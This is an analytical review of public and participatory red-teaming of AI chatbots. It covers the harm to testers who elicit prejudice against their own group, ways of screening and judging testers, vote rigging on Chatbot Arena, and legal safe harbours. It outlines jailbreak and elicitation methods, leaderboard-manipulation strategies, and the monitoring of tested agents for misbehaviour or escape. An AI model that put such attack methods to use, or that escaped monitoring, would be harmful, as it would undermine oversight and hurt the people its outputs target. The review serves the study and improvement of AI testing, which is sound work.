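People who test a model for prejudice against their own group have to read that prejudice, and often have to prompt the model to express it. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. The derogatory word for these universities is *jibangdae*, and many Koreans assume that people who attended them are less able. Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, express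 this prejudice.

Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 unclear. Many drew on their own lives. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area wanted only graduates of prestigious universities. The tutor asked ChatGPT to play a parent who interviews a *jibangdae* graduate and then disparages the candidate to a friend. ChatGPT added that the candidate looked shabby and spoke without confidence, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. Participants counted 17 cases in which models added prejudices that weren't in the prompt.

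The participants were convinced that outsiders couldn't have asked such good questions. The study doesn't show whether they were right, because no outsiders tried and the participants judged their own work. Some of the prompts also openly asked for insults, and any Korean who knew the stereotype could have written those.

Questionnaires before and after the session showed large increases in distress and negative feelings. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma and rated their group's standing lower, although the second effect was barely statistically significant. Their opinion of themselves as individuals didn't measurably change. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Some took the chatbot's contemptuous replies as the opinion of society, and one said "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Another felt ashamed of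 trying to get ChatGPT to agree that *jibangdae* students were inferior.

Most of them nevertheless described the experience positively and wanted to take part again, and 14 said that 45 minutes was too short. They talked about protecting others at universities in their region, and about learning not to trust AI so readily. It would be patronising to assume they didn't mean it, though people may be polite about a study when talking to the researchers who ran it.

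Kim and colleagues had no control group, so they can't separate the effect of attacking one's own group from that of reading any abuse for 45 minutes. They also didn't check whether the distress lasted. They turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so the people most likely to suffer weren't in the study. Participants could stop at any time on full pay, and researchers with training in counselling watched for distress. Organisers of a contest with thousands of entrants would struggle to offer the same care.

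Organisers could easily adopt one of the researchers' suggestions, which is to give testers credit for finding good responses as well as bad ones. If a chatbot's refusal to accept an insulting premise counted, testers could do well without having to hear an insult. STAR's results suggest another way to reduce the burden. If outsiders attack about as successfully as insiders, organisers could ask insiders to choose the targets and rate the results, and leave most of the attacking to others. Insiders would still have to read some abuse, and they would lose the part of the work that gave Kim's participants a sense of achievement.

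Deng and colleagues recruited students partly to avoid burdening marginalised communities with an untested tool. That was considerate, but it left open how well the tool would work for those communities.

### Can one person speak for a group?

According to the University of Tokyo (2024), the six people who represented Japan at the Singapore event came from that university, Kyoto University, a national research centre for language models, Japan's AI safety institute and the country's deep-learning association. They named the advantages that graduates of prestigious universities have as one form of local bias. They may well have been right, but the people who suffer from that bias were probably not among them. India tested only Hindi and English in person, although it has many other languages. IMDA accepts that such small groups may not reflect the diversity within each country.

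Members of a group also disagree with one another. Insiders in STAR found a violation in half of the hate-speech conversations they rated, while outsiders found one in 41%. Membership of the target group is therefore a weak predictor of how someone will rate a particular conversation. An organiser who invites one Black woman and treats her ratings as representative of Black women in general will often be wrong.

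The objection matters much less for finding flaws than for rating them. The student who compared the pictures of Pakistanis and Indians didn't need to speak for Pakistan, because others could look at the same pictures. Rating how offensive an output is takes several people from the group, preferably with their reasons, which STAR tried to provide through its arbitrators. A simple majority vote among the general public could reject a complaint that only a minority understands. Deng and colleagues asked the 84 crowdworkers who checked the students' reports whether they could understand why the student found the output harmful, which is fairer than asking whether they agreed.

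Finding several people from a small group can be difficult. Weidinger and colleagues couldn't recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men as they wanted. When fewer people from a group take part, each of them has to read more of the abuse about that group.

### Does anyone act on the findings?

A common complaint about consultation is that organisers listen but change nothing. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside organisations, found that internal dynamics influence which targets teams choose, what resources they get and how legitimate others consider the work. An outsider's report may therefore lead to no change for reasons unrelated to its quality.

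Ten industry practitioners looked at the reports from Deng's students and said they could imagine using the method in their own work. Their interest is encouraging, but it doesn't show that any flaw was fixed. The four practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed were more specific. They wanted to know what the testers had covered and whether they could repeat a successful attack after trying to fix the problem. Practitioners may sympathise with a vivid account of harm but do nothing about it if it leaves out the exact prompt.

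Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that exercises run with public bodies serve the public interest better and help civil society set the agenda. They aren't neutral, since several of them helped run such exercises. The Singapore workshops support part of their case, because participants chose which prejudices to test and so had a say in the design of the contest, though not of the models.

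The Singapore data has also had some use beyond the event. *Red Teaming for Trust* (Kundu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the main aim as establishing a baseline for how models perform across the region's languages and cultures. IMDA rewarded short attempts because it planned to turn the data into benchmarks, and a single message is easy to run again on a new model. In the in-person contest, 86% of the accepted outputs took only one message. A government programme in India planned a similar exercise in more Indian languages.

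IMDA's report made recommendations to developers, but it came out only two months after the online contest, too soon to show whether developers had followed them. The 2026 contest tested for data leaks instead of repeating the bias tests, so it can't show whether models have become less biased since 2024.

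## How do organisers check that reviewers are competent?

An organiser who screens testers can turn away somebody who would have found a serious flaw, or admit somebody who wastes the staff's time. If the organiser pools everyone's findings, turning away the good tester is usually the worse mistake, because staff can't recover a finding that nobody sent in. Admitting the wrong person does more harm when testers get a model without safeguards or grade the severity of other people's findings. A screen that suits a panel of severity graders may therefore be too strict for a contest.

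### Qualifications on paper

Application forms usually ask about degrees, jobs and publications. These show how long someone has worked on a subject, which matters when reviewing requires specialist knowledge. For example, someone with no training in biology can't tell whether a chatbot's laboratory instructions would work.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI officially describes what makes an evaluator qualified. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Those companies must have independent external evaluators test a model, unless it is at least as safe as a suitable existing model or they search early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and find no one qualified.

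Under the code, external evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they are testing for, plus skill and experience in evaluating models. They must also keep information secure and agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. For evaluation teams in general, the code gives three examples of suitable technical expertise:

- a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
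- having designed an evaluation method that is published and peer-reviewed, or widely used
- three years' work in a relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

The Melbourne lawyer who topped Gray Swan's original rankings and many of the people who can recognise a local stereotype would probably fit none of these examples. The examples are only indicative, so a company could still hire such people. It could also hire someone with an impressive CV who has never broken a model. The company decides who is qualified, and the code lets it rely on external evaluators' own assurances that they have enough staff.

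Illinois has a looser definition of competence, written for auditors of AI developers. Its governor signed a law on 6 July 2026 that made it the first state to mandate independent safety audits of the most advanced models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of such models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The audit report must name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature.

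These auditors check whether a company has followed the law and its own safety plan. They don't have to look for new flaws, so a careful accountant with technical help might do the job better than a gifted hacker.

Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that Illinois has no licence, register or disciplinary board for auditors of AI developers. They co-founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit from a formal profession, but they are right about the law's text. Their suggestion that the law rules out specialist evaluators who have research relationships with developers is less convincing. The law prohibits a "financial interest" without defining it, and an unpaid research collaboration may not count as one.

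### Past record

Bounty platforms can look at how a person's earlier reports turned out. HackerOne keeps a running total of points for each researcher, called reputation. In HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation*, the company acknowledged that this total occasionally hid quality behind quantity. It therefore added a score called Signal, which HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* defines as a researcher's average points per report. The points depend on how the programme closes each report, and HackerOne's *Reputation* lists them:

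| Outcome of the report | Reputation points | Counts towards Signal? |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | +7 | Yes |
| Informative (true, but needs no action) | 0 | No |
| Duplicate | +2, 0 or −5, depending on the original report | No |
| Withdrawn by the researcher | 0 | No |
| Not applicable | −5 | Yes |
| Spam | −10 | Yes |

If a researcher has sent *v* valid reports, *a* that were not applicable and *s* that were spam, their Signal is

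(7*v* − 5*a* − 10*s*) / (*v* + *a* + *s*).

Someone with seven valid reports, two not applicable and one spam would have a Signal of 2.9. In HackerOne's own example, Alice and Bob each have 141 reputation points, but their Signals are 4.6 and 2.09. If neither sent any spam, about 80% of Alice's scored reports and 59% of Bob's were valid.

A programme can refuse reports from anybody whose Signal is too low. The volunteers behind Node.js, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, set a minimum of 1.0 after receiving more than 30 reports in a month over the winter holidays. They explain in *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* that low-quality reports were taking time from real security work. The threshold is fairly low, because a researcher who sends no spam reaches 1.0 with as many valid reports as rejected ones.

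Such a score is unreliable at first. HackerOne calculates it only for people with more than three closed reports. Suppose each of someone's reports has a 30% chance of being valid, independent of the others. After four scored reports, this person has a 35% chance of reaching 1.0. Someone whose reports each have a 70% chance of being valid has an 8% chance of scoring below 1.0. After 20 scored reports, these chances drop to about 5% and 2%.

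Checks based on a reviewer's record disadvantage people who have none the most. Since 19 February 2026, newcomers without a score have had to contact the Node.js team through a chat server instead of HackerOne. They could first build up a record in other programmes, but an AI researcher who has found a single flaw is unlikely to do so.

Researchers can also improve their Signal score without getting better at research. Severity doesn't affect Signal, so four trivial valid reports earn the maximum of 7, while one excellent report and three rejected ones earn −2. Researchers who expect a rejection can withdraw the report without lowering their score. Reporting flaws that others have already reported doesn't affect the score either. HackerOne has a separate score for severity, called Impact. It is the average number of points per bounty, and is higher for researchers who earn more than a programme's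 usual payment.

Some of these loopholes exist for good reasons. A researcher can't know that somebody else has already reported a flaw, and a score that penalised every borderline report would discourage people from sending them. In *Reputation, Signal & Impact Calculation Enhancements*, johnk lists "peace of mind" about informative reports and giving priority to recent performance among the aims of HackerOne's revised scoring.

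### Qualifying rounds

Organisers can give everyone the same test instead of relying on their history. In September and October 2024, Humane Intelligence ran an online contest as part of a pilot study by NIST, the US government's standards institute. Any US resident aged 18 or over could join. Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people enrolled and attacked three models. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that the wider study included seven applications from five organisations.

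The contest used harmless rules to represent serious ones. Participants tried to make a television chatbot give away the endings of shows, which stood in for leaking private or dangerous information. They also tried to get a meal planner to include ingredients a user was allergic to, and a travel assistant to state falsehoods confidently. NIST's (2025) instructions give the example of driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. A chatbot also failed if it withheld information it should have shared.

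Humane Intelligence then selected red teamers from the 30 highest scorers for an in-person exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security, in October 2024. An undisclosed US government partner helped organise it. Two teams attacked AI office software submitted by four model owners. One model turned text into video, and another answered questions about documents. The teams looked for six kinds of risk from a NIST list and also had to judge whether the list was useful for red teaming.

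The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that about 40 people took part over two days and found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards, or about 3.5 each. Forty people can't all have come from the top 30, so either some joined by another route or one of the figures is imprecise. The organisers never officially published their report, as a participant confirmed in *unofficial publication* (2025).

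The published accounts contain no evidence that the selection led to the 139 findings. Kennedy and colleagues describe both rounds without giving results for either. NIST's totals combine the red teamers' conversations with scripted tests and ordinary users' sessions. The two rounds also differed in products, tasks and working conditions, so even a full set of results wouldn't show how much the selection helped.

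The effect of picking top scorers depends on how well first-round scores predict second-round scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 30 of 457 people will average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. Some of them will be highly skilled and others lucky. In the second round, the same 30 will average only about 1 standard deviation above the mean if the correlation between rounds is 0.5, and about 0.4 if it is 0.2. Tricking a chatbot into revealing how a series ends is quite different from attacking a video generator, so the correlation may not have been high.

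A qualifying round also excludes people whose strengths it doesn't test. A pharmacist who would notice a dangerous error about medicines might have no talent for extracting spoilers. Others won't have time for an unpaid trial. An online round is also easy to cheat in, because the organiser can't see who is at the keyboard or what help they have. Bringing the finalists together in one room makes cheating harder. Kennedy and colleagues write that the team, though chosen by score, came from a broad range of backgrounds, cultures and disciplines.

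### Training and certificates

Gray Swan has turned the qualifying round into a longer process that also teaches participants. In June 2025, it introduced weekly challenges in jailbreaking, prompt injection and image-based attacks. Gray Swan (2025) reported that it had already hired more than ten contractors, several full-time staff and interns from its contestants. McDermott explained in *Proving Ground* that participants built up a profile with performance figures and credentials that they could show to employers.

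The company expanded this route when it relaunched its Arena in October 2026. Newcomers can start with beginners' challenges, which stay open between the large contests, and earn training certificates. Gray Swan may then invite the best performers to work on real tests for customers. Kahn reports that the vetted people in its private contests also sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes attack models without safeguards. Gray Swan's *Latest News* presents the new site as a way to make red teaming more accessible to people of all backgrounds.

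This route lets an organiser observe the same person many times on different tasks, which should make it more reliable than a single round. It also requires no degree or previous job. But it favours people who can practise every week without guaranteed pay, and those who are good at the kinds of attack Gray Swan sets. If solutions circulate on a chat server, someone could earn a certificate by copying them.

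A certificate is most useful when the buyer knows what the holder had to do to get it. Completing a course is much weaker evidence of competence than solving an unfamiliar task under supervision, but both might earn a similar badge. Gray Swan also has an interest in the badge's reputation, because it sets the challenges, issues the certificates and sells the holders' work. Its hiring record shows that it trusted a few contestants enough to pay them, but not how they compared with people hired in the usual way.

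### Judging the report instead of the person

The organisers of the 2024 red-team event at DEF CON let anyone test OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's language model, and screened the reports instead of the participants. Over two days, 495 participants wrote 200 reports. The organisers paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available, according to *To Err is AI*.

A single successful jailbreak was not supposed to be enough. Participants received a model card, a document describing what the model is for and how well it should perform, and had to show that the model systematically departed from it. The card included deliberately unachievable claims. One was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups, as the winner of the prize for best single submission, Colin Shea-Blymyer, recalls in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. (CSET is a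 research centre at Georgetown University.)

One toxic answer is consistent with that claim, which allows a 5% failure rate. Even if the claim is true, 20 questions will produce at least two failures about 26% of the time, but 200 questions will produce at least 20 failures less than 1% of the time. The observed failure rate is 10% in both cases, but only the larger sample is good evidence against the card, so the organisers asked for hundreds of samples for the larger awards.

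An on-site panel from the Allen Institute and its partner, UL Research Institutes, judged whether the problem in each report was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the model card. *To Err is AI* compares each decision to a small peer review. To save time, the panel started with quick checks and continued only if a report passed them. It sent most reports back at this stage, usually because they demonstrated a known kind of failure once instead of showing a systematic flaw. Volunteers helped participants improve their reports and try again.

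*To Err is AI* doesn't give the number of accepted reports, but the payments imply that at most 110 of the 200 reports earned money, assuming no award was below $50. One participant, a security engineer, earned $2,350, nearly a third of the total. This included two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus, which leaves enough for seven $50 awards. The remaining $5,050 could have paid for at most 101 more reports. The number of paid reports is probably much lower than 110 because other people also won $500 awards.

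The panel changed its rules while the event was running, and this caused most of the disputes. The engineer first submitted single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. The panel then introduced the $50 awards for interesting single examples, alongside $500 for systematic flaws. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each, so the panel stopped accepting single ones at the end of the first day, which frustrated the engineer again. After several discussions, he wrote the systematic reports that won most of his money. *To Err is AI* concludes that he wouldn't have persisted without the early payments. That seems plausible, though it rests on one person's story.

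On the second day, the organisers also began requiring reports in English, because the judges had difficulty grading reports in other languages. Shea-Blymyer's first successful attack had switched between Japanese and Korean. The new rule made the judging more reliable but excluded flaws that only speakers of other languages would notice.

Shea-Blymyer, who seems to be the "policy researcher" in *To Err is AI*, won the prize with a report about legal advice. The researcher asked the model to summarise an invented Nevada law on AI and food hygiene, and it supplied a bill number and a description. The report first had eight such prompts. The panel asked for 20, so Shea-Blymyer wrote 12 more. The organisers then changed the model card to rule out legal advice.

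This finding was useful because lawyers have submitted cases invented by chatbots to courts. But other documentation for OLMo, which participants hadn't seen, already ruled out legal advice, and changing the card didn't stop the model from inventing laws. While checking reports of jailbreaks, the panel also discovered that somebody had set up the safety filter incorrectly. It was supposed to block harmful requests outright, but instead it prompted the model to answer again with an instruction to refuse. Many participants had therefore been attacking a weaker system than the panel thought.

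Judging reviewers by their reports avoids excluding people who lack a degree or a track record, but it favours those who can present statistical evidence in English within two days. It also offers some protection against cheating, because the event's software recorded every prompt and answer and participants couldn't hide attempts that went against their case. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data.

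The judges need to be competent too. This panel could call on legal experts and had to work out whether particular chemical formulas were dangerous. *To Err is AI* suggests that judging the reports was manageable partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds and sent in similar reports. A more varied group of hackers would have needed a panel with broader expertise. The paper advises companies that can't judge reports about a particular use of their model to consider prohibiting that use.

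### Automated judges

Two hundred reports kept the panel busy for a whole weekend, so people can't review every attempt in a contest with more than a million. In Gray Swan's spring 2025 competition, an AI system judged the attacks first and human experts heard appeals. Automated judges are cheap, fast and consistent, but when real successes are rare, even a small error rate can mean that many of the successes they record are false.

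Suppose that 34 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and that an AI judge recognises 95% of the successes and wrongly accepts 2% of the failures. It will accept about 32 successes and 19 failures, so about 37% of the attacks it accepts will have failed, even though it judges about 98% of all attacks correctly. If half of all attacks succeeded, only about 2% of those it accepted would have failed. The problem therefore gets worse as models become harder to break.

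Appeals correct the judge only when it has rejected a successful attack, because a contestant who has won points for a failed one has no reason to complain. An organiser would also have to check a random sample of accepted attacks. The stricter AI judge that Gray Swan used for its benchmark probably removed some of the false successes.

Contestants can also learn what a judge rewards. In Anthropic's 2024 bounty, some learned that very long answers scored well. *To Err is AI* reports that the automated scores available to participants at DEF CON were "more confusing than useful". Participants could not label the model's answers themselves, and the paper calls the ability to do so the most valuable feature to add. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) argues that automation works well when the task has clear limits, but that deciding what counts as harm is often subjective.

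Human judges are also imperfect. In NIST's pilot, annotators were asked whether an application had broken its rules, but in 223 of 964 assessments they skipped this question because of their earlier answers. In 111 of the other 741 (15%), they answered "unable to determine", although the rules concerned simple matters such as spoilers and recipes.

Adding judges can make decisions more accurate. The rules of GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, a contest run by the mobile industry's trade association, assign three random judges to each entry and require two to approve it. If each judge is right 80% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time, but a vote won't correct mistakes that all three make.

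### Does screening predict what people will find?

To test a screening process properly, an organiser would have to admit some people who failed it. Anthropic turned away 395 of the 800 applicants to its bounty in 2024, so the results can't show whether the people it accepted were better. The organisers of NIST's pilot could have tested their screening by also inviting 30 people at random from the other 427 and grading both groups' reports without knowing who had written them.

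In the contest that HackerOne ran with Hack The Box in 2025, players who did well on the easier tasks were far more likely to solve the hardest one. This is some indirect evidence that easier tasks can help identify competent reviewers, but all the tasks came from the same contest and had known solutions. Finding a flaw that nobody has planted may take more patience or a different idea of where to look.

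Records from real bounties are harder to interpret. Maillart and colleagues found that experienced researchers who stayed with one programme became less likely to find another bug there. Their record may still be a good reason to invite them to another programme, especially if the new system has similar weaknesses.

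## How is good faith checked, and how are honest testers protected?

A biologist testing a chatbot's safeguards and a person who wants to make a weapon might type the same question, and nobody at the company can see what either means to do with the answer. Organisers therefore infer a tester's intentions from who the tester is, how they behave during the test and whether they report what they find. Reporting is limited evidence of good faith, because someone who planned to misuse a jailbreak could report it, collect the reward and keep a copy.

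HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the bounty platform's guide to legal protection for testers, defines good faith in nearly the same words as a 2022 US Department of Justice policy. Good-faith research means using a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make such systems safer. Research for extortion doesn't qualify. An organiser can directly observe only one of the three parts of this definition, whether the tester took care to avoid harm.

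### What each check can show

An identity check shows that testers are who they say they are and lets the organiser find them later. A background check can turn up a history of fraud or computer crime, but a person with bad intentions and no record will pass both. These checks also put off some honest people, such as a tester whose employer would disapprove. An organiser who gives testers less dangerous things to test doesn't need to trust them as much. Kahn reports that every model in Gray Swan's public Arena has its safeguards switched on, unlike some models in its private contests.

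A company can also register accounts for testing, so that its staff know in advance why the people using them repeatedly ask about explosives. Registration links every message to a name, but it doesn't show who typed the message or what the tester did with the answers.

Rules of engagement set out which systems people may test and what they must do if something goes wrong. A typical rule tells testers who find other people's data to stop, report it and delete their copies. Staff can enforce this rule without guessing at motives, because a tester who finds one customer's record and then downloads a thousand more has broken it whatever the reason. Compliance doesn't prove good faith, however, since a tester could follow every rule and still sell a jailbreak they found.

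Monitoring shows whether testers keep to the rules, at least on the systems the organiser can see. AI agents make this harder because they can take many steps while their users aren't paying attention. In the Arena that Gray Swan relaunched in October 2026, a human participant must direct every agent being tested. If the company catches someone ignoring an agent's misbehaviour, it bars them from that contest and future ones. It also runs the tests in simulated environments, checks with outside help whether an agent could escape, and watches for signs that one has.

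Under the rule, it is clear who is responsible when an agent does something it shouldn't, but not how closely anyone was watching. The log may look the same whether someone missed a bad step or deliberately let it happen. Exclusion works best on people who have something to lose, such as a high ranking or the prospect of paid work. An attacker who joined only to learn a technique can simply leave, or return under another name.

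### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

Staff can check a reported jailbreak by rerunning it, but they can't check whether a rating is honest in the same way. Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, ranks them entirely by visitors' votes. A visitor types a question, two randomly chosen models answer it anonymously, and the visitor votes for the better answer before the site reveals the models' names. A high rank is valuable publicity for a company.

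*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and four universities, shows that hiding models' names offers little protection against people voting for a favourite. Models have recognisable styles, and for most of the 22 models studied, simple software could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether a given model had written an answer. The researchers then used about 1.7 million past votes to simulate an attack on a copy of the ranking, in which the attacker voted only when the target model seemed to be one of the two being compared.

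| Change in the simulated ranking | False votes | Rounds the attacker had to play |
|---|---|---|
| From 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 1st down to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The model that climbed from fifth to first started with 47,703 votes, so the false votes added less than 7%. The attacker had to play far more rounds than there were false votes because the site picks the models at random. With 129 models and two in each round, a particular model appears in about one round in 65.

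Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker could also use the other 64 rounds. The site calculates all the ratings together, so a vote between two models can slightly shift the position of a third. In simulations with 20,000 rigged rounds, the new kind of attack raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with about four for the earlier kind. In several of these tests the model started in 92nd place, and the Google and university researchers had found that a model needs fewer votes to gain a place near the bottom. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the attack's gain by only about one place.

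Min and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic test with 25 models, in which the attacker had to identify the models from their answers. The average gain was about five places for an attacker who had the past voting records and three for one who knew only the public scores.

### What stops a rigged vote

Defences can't stop an attacker who hires enough people to vote, so *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* measures how much they add to the cost. An attacker who needs *N* rounds pays

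⌈*N*/*m*⌉ × *a* + *N* × *c* + *d*,

where *m* is the number of rounds the site allows per account, *a* is the price of an account, *c* is the cost of each round and *d* is the one-off cost of the software that recognises the model. The brackets mean rounding up. The researchers put *d* at $440, and without defences the attacker would pay little else.

If accounts cost $1 each and the site allows 100 rounds on each, the 45,000 rounds needed to move from second to first would add $450, which is trivial for an AI company. The researchers thought that ignoring repeated questions might work better, because the attacker would have to spend about $2.20 preparing each new one, or $99,000 for 45,000 rounds. However, Min and colleagues' attack still worked with questions that their software hadn't seen before, so the real cost could be much lower.

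Both groups also tried to identify dishonest voters by comparing each person's votes with the usual pattern. This caught attackers who voted at random whenever their chosen model was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking in those rounds. The site could expose the second kind by publishing slightly inaccurate scores, but this would make the ranking less accurate for everyone. Min and colleagues found that mixing in some ordinary votes cut the detection rate for one of their attacks to 20% and reduced the attacker's gain by less than 15%.

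The same test can flag honest people with unusual tastes. At the threshold the researchers used, about 1% of honest voters would fail it. If a site had 10,000 honest voters and 20 dishonest ones, and the test caught all 20, about five in six of the people it flagged would be honest.

Two other defences had mixed results. Suspending accounts that kept casting the same vote removed 80% of the gain from one simple attack. Discarding votes against a strong favourite worked less well, and Min and colleagues' attacks still gained at least six places under the strictest setting. That filter also deletes honest votes. For example, if one model beats another 75% of the time, a filter set at 70% removes every vote for the weaker model.

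The site's operator learned of the problem in August 2024 and worked with the Google and university researchers on its defences. The site already had bot protection and limits on how fast people could vote, and it discarded votes when an answer gave away the model's name. The operator was also adding logins and another test for bots, although honest visitors may behave differently once they have to log in. The operator said in the paper that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. This is only mildly reassuring, because the simulations suggest a careful attacker would be hard to notice. Neither group cast false votes on the real site, so the studies don't show how well its combined defences would work.

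### The risks to honest testers

Rules against attackers also affect people who are trying to help. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies in early 2024. The companies' terms of service prohibited much of what red teamers do, including getting past safeguards. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. They found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies.

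They do describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote an article showing that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney banned him twice after he first reported his results. He opened two more accounts to finish the work, and the company banned those too without refunding his subscriptions. Southen is also one of the 23 people who wrote the safe-harbour paper.

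Longpre and colleagues think that the fear of suspension distorts research as well as reducing it. Some people choose milder topics, share their findings only with close contacts, or test models they can download and run themselves, where no company can close their account. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the researchers and their colleagues. They acknowledge that it leaves out anyone the terms of service deterred entirely, who would be the most important people to ask.

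### Would a safe harbour shelter attackers?

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies offer good-faith researchers a legal safe harbour, which would protect them from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension. Both would cover research into any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids, such as producing hate speech, as well as into conventional security flaws. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta already had safe harbours for security research, but Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide alone who had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal.

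Longpre and colleagues propose that protection should depend on what a person had done, so that attackers couldn't qualify just by claiming to be researchers once a company noticed them. Researchers would have to test only permitted systems, avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If challenged, they would have to justify their conduct in court. Someone who had sold a jailbreak would fail these conditions, and even researchers who met them wouldn't be protected from criminal charges.

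This answer is convincing for lawsuits, because the promise gives an attacker almost nothing, but less so for suspensions. If the company won't close an attacker's account, the attacker immediately gets more attempts at the model, and a later investigation can't undo what they have learned.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers register their names, institutions, topics and dates before testing. If an AI company's systems flag an account, staff can check whether the activity matches the registered plan and whether the researcher has followed the disclosure rules. They can suspend an account that isn't registered. A researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who decides within about 30 days. Universities or nonprofits could also approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse.

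Registration would probably deter most attackers, but it would favour people backed by an institution. The Melbourne lawyer who topped Gray Swan's original rankings might have had nobody to vouch for them. A company that wants both security and broad participation could give registered researchers stronger protection while offering everyone else a fair appeal. Longpre and colleagues accept that more evidence is needed on the balance between wider testing and misuse.

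### What American law protects

In a 2022 policy, the Justice Department said it would no longer seek criminal charges over good-faith security research under the main US anti-hacking law, according to CyberScoop. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing. It also covers only research on security flaws, and a chatbot giving worse advice to women may not count as one. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that Congress encouraged protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

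Another possible threat was section 1201 of US copyright law, which bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Every three years, the government considers requests for exemptions. One petitioner requested one for research on bias in generative AI, and supporters, including HackerOne and a group of academics, wanted to extend it to other harmful outputs.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing the request for an exemption, even though it described the research as socially important and probably a lawful use of any copyrighted material. It concluded that testers' difficulties came from companies' terms of service and control over their own platforms. The exemption wouldn't have stopped Midjourney from closing Southen's accounts.

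The office also doubted that ordinary red teaming breaks digital locks at all. A jailbreak goes through the same filters as any other prompt, and a banned tester who opens a new account still logs in with a valid password. Breaking into the login system would be different. Levy's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* reports that the Library of Congress accepted the office's recommendation against an exemption. The federal telecommunications agency had favoured an AI exemption, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

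The refusal came with some good news for testers, because the office thinks most jailbreaking doesn't violate section 1201. But a court could disagree, and companies can still enforce their terms of service. The office suggested that Congress might want to act and invited new evidence for the next round.

### HackerOne's 2026 terms

HackerOne (2026) announced a voluntary alternative for companies, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, on 20 January. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of their AI systems as authorised and not to take legal action over it. They also make limited exceptions to their terms of service and support the researcher if someone else sues.

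HackerOne's guide says that a company shouldn't decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues had called this the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. The guide cites their 2024 proposal and *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, their 2025 paper on how outsiders should report AI flaws, among the recommendations behind the new terms. It also says that a company may not withdraw the protection retroactively.

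If a company and a tester disagree about good faith, the guide refers them to best practices and standards, but it doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute. It also doesn't guarantee that testers' accounts will stay open. The terms apply only to systems the company owns or controls, so if a shop adopts them for a chatbot that runs on another company's model, the model's developer could still take action against a tester.

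HackerOne applies its older safe harbour for conventional security research to new programmes by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. The announcement of the AI version lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers but doesn't name any company that had adopted the AI terms. There seems to be no public list of AI developers that had adopted them by late 2026, so testers have to check each programme's page for a badge. Other companies' promises can be narrower. IBM (2025) defines the research it protects as testing or investigating a security flaw, which may leave out someone who gets a model to produce racist answers.

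### Can testers trust the organiser?

Organisers have their own interests, including financial ones. AI companies funded the prizes for Gray Swan's October 2026 contest. Gray Swan also helps Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI test models before release, and it publishes results that compare their models. This gives it a reason not to embarrass its customers, although they would gain little from a contest that everyone knew was lenient. Naming the sponsors lets readers take this conflict of interest into account but doesn't remove it.

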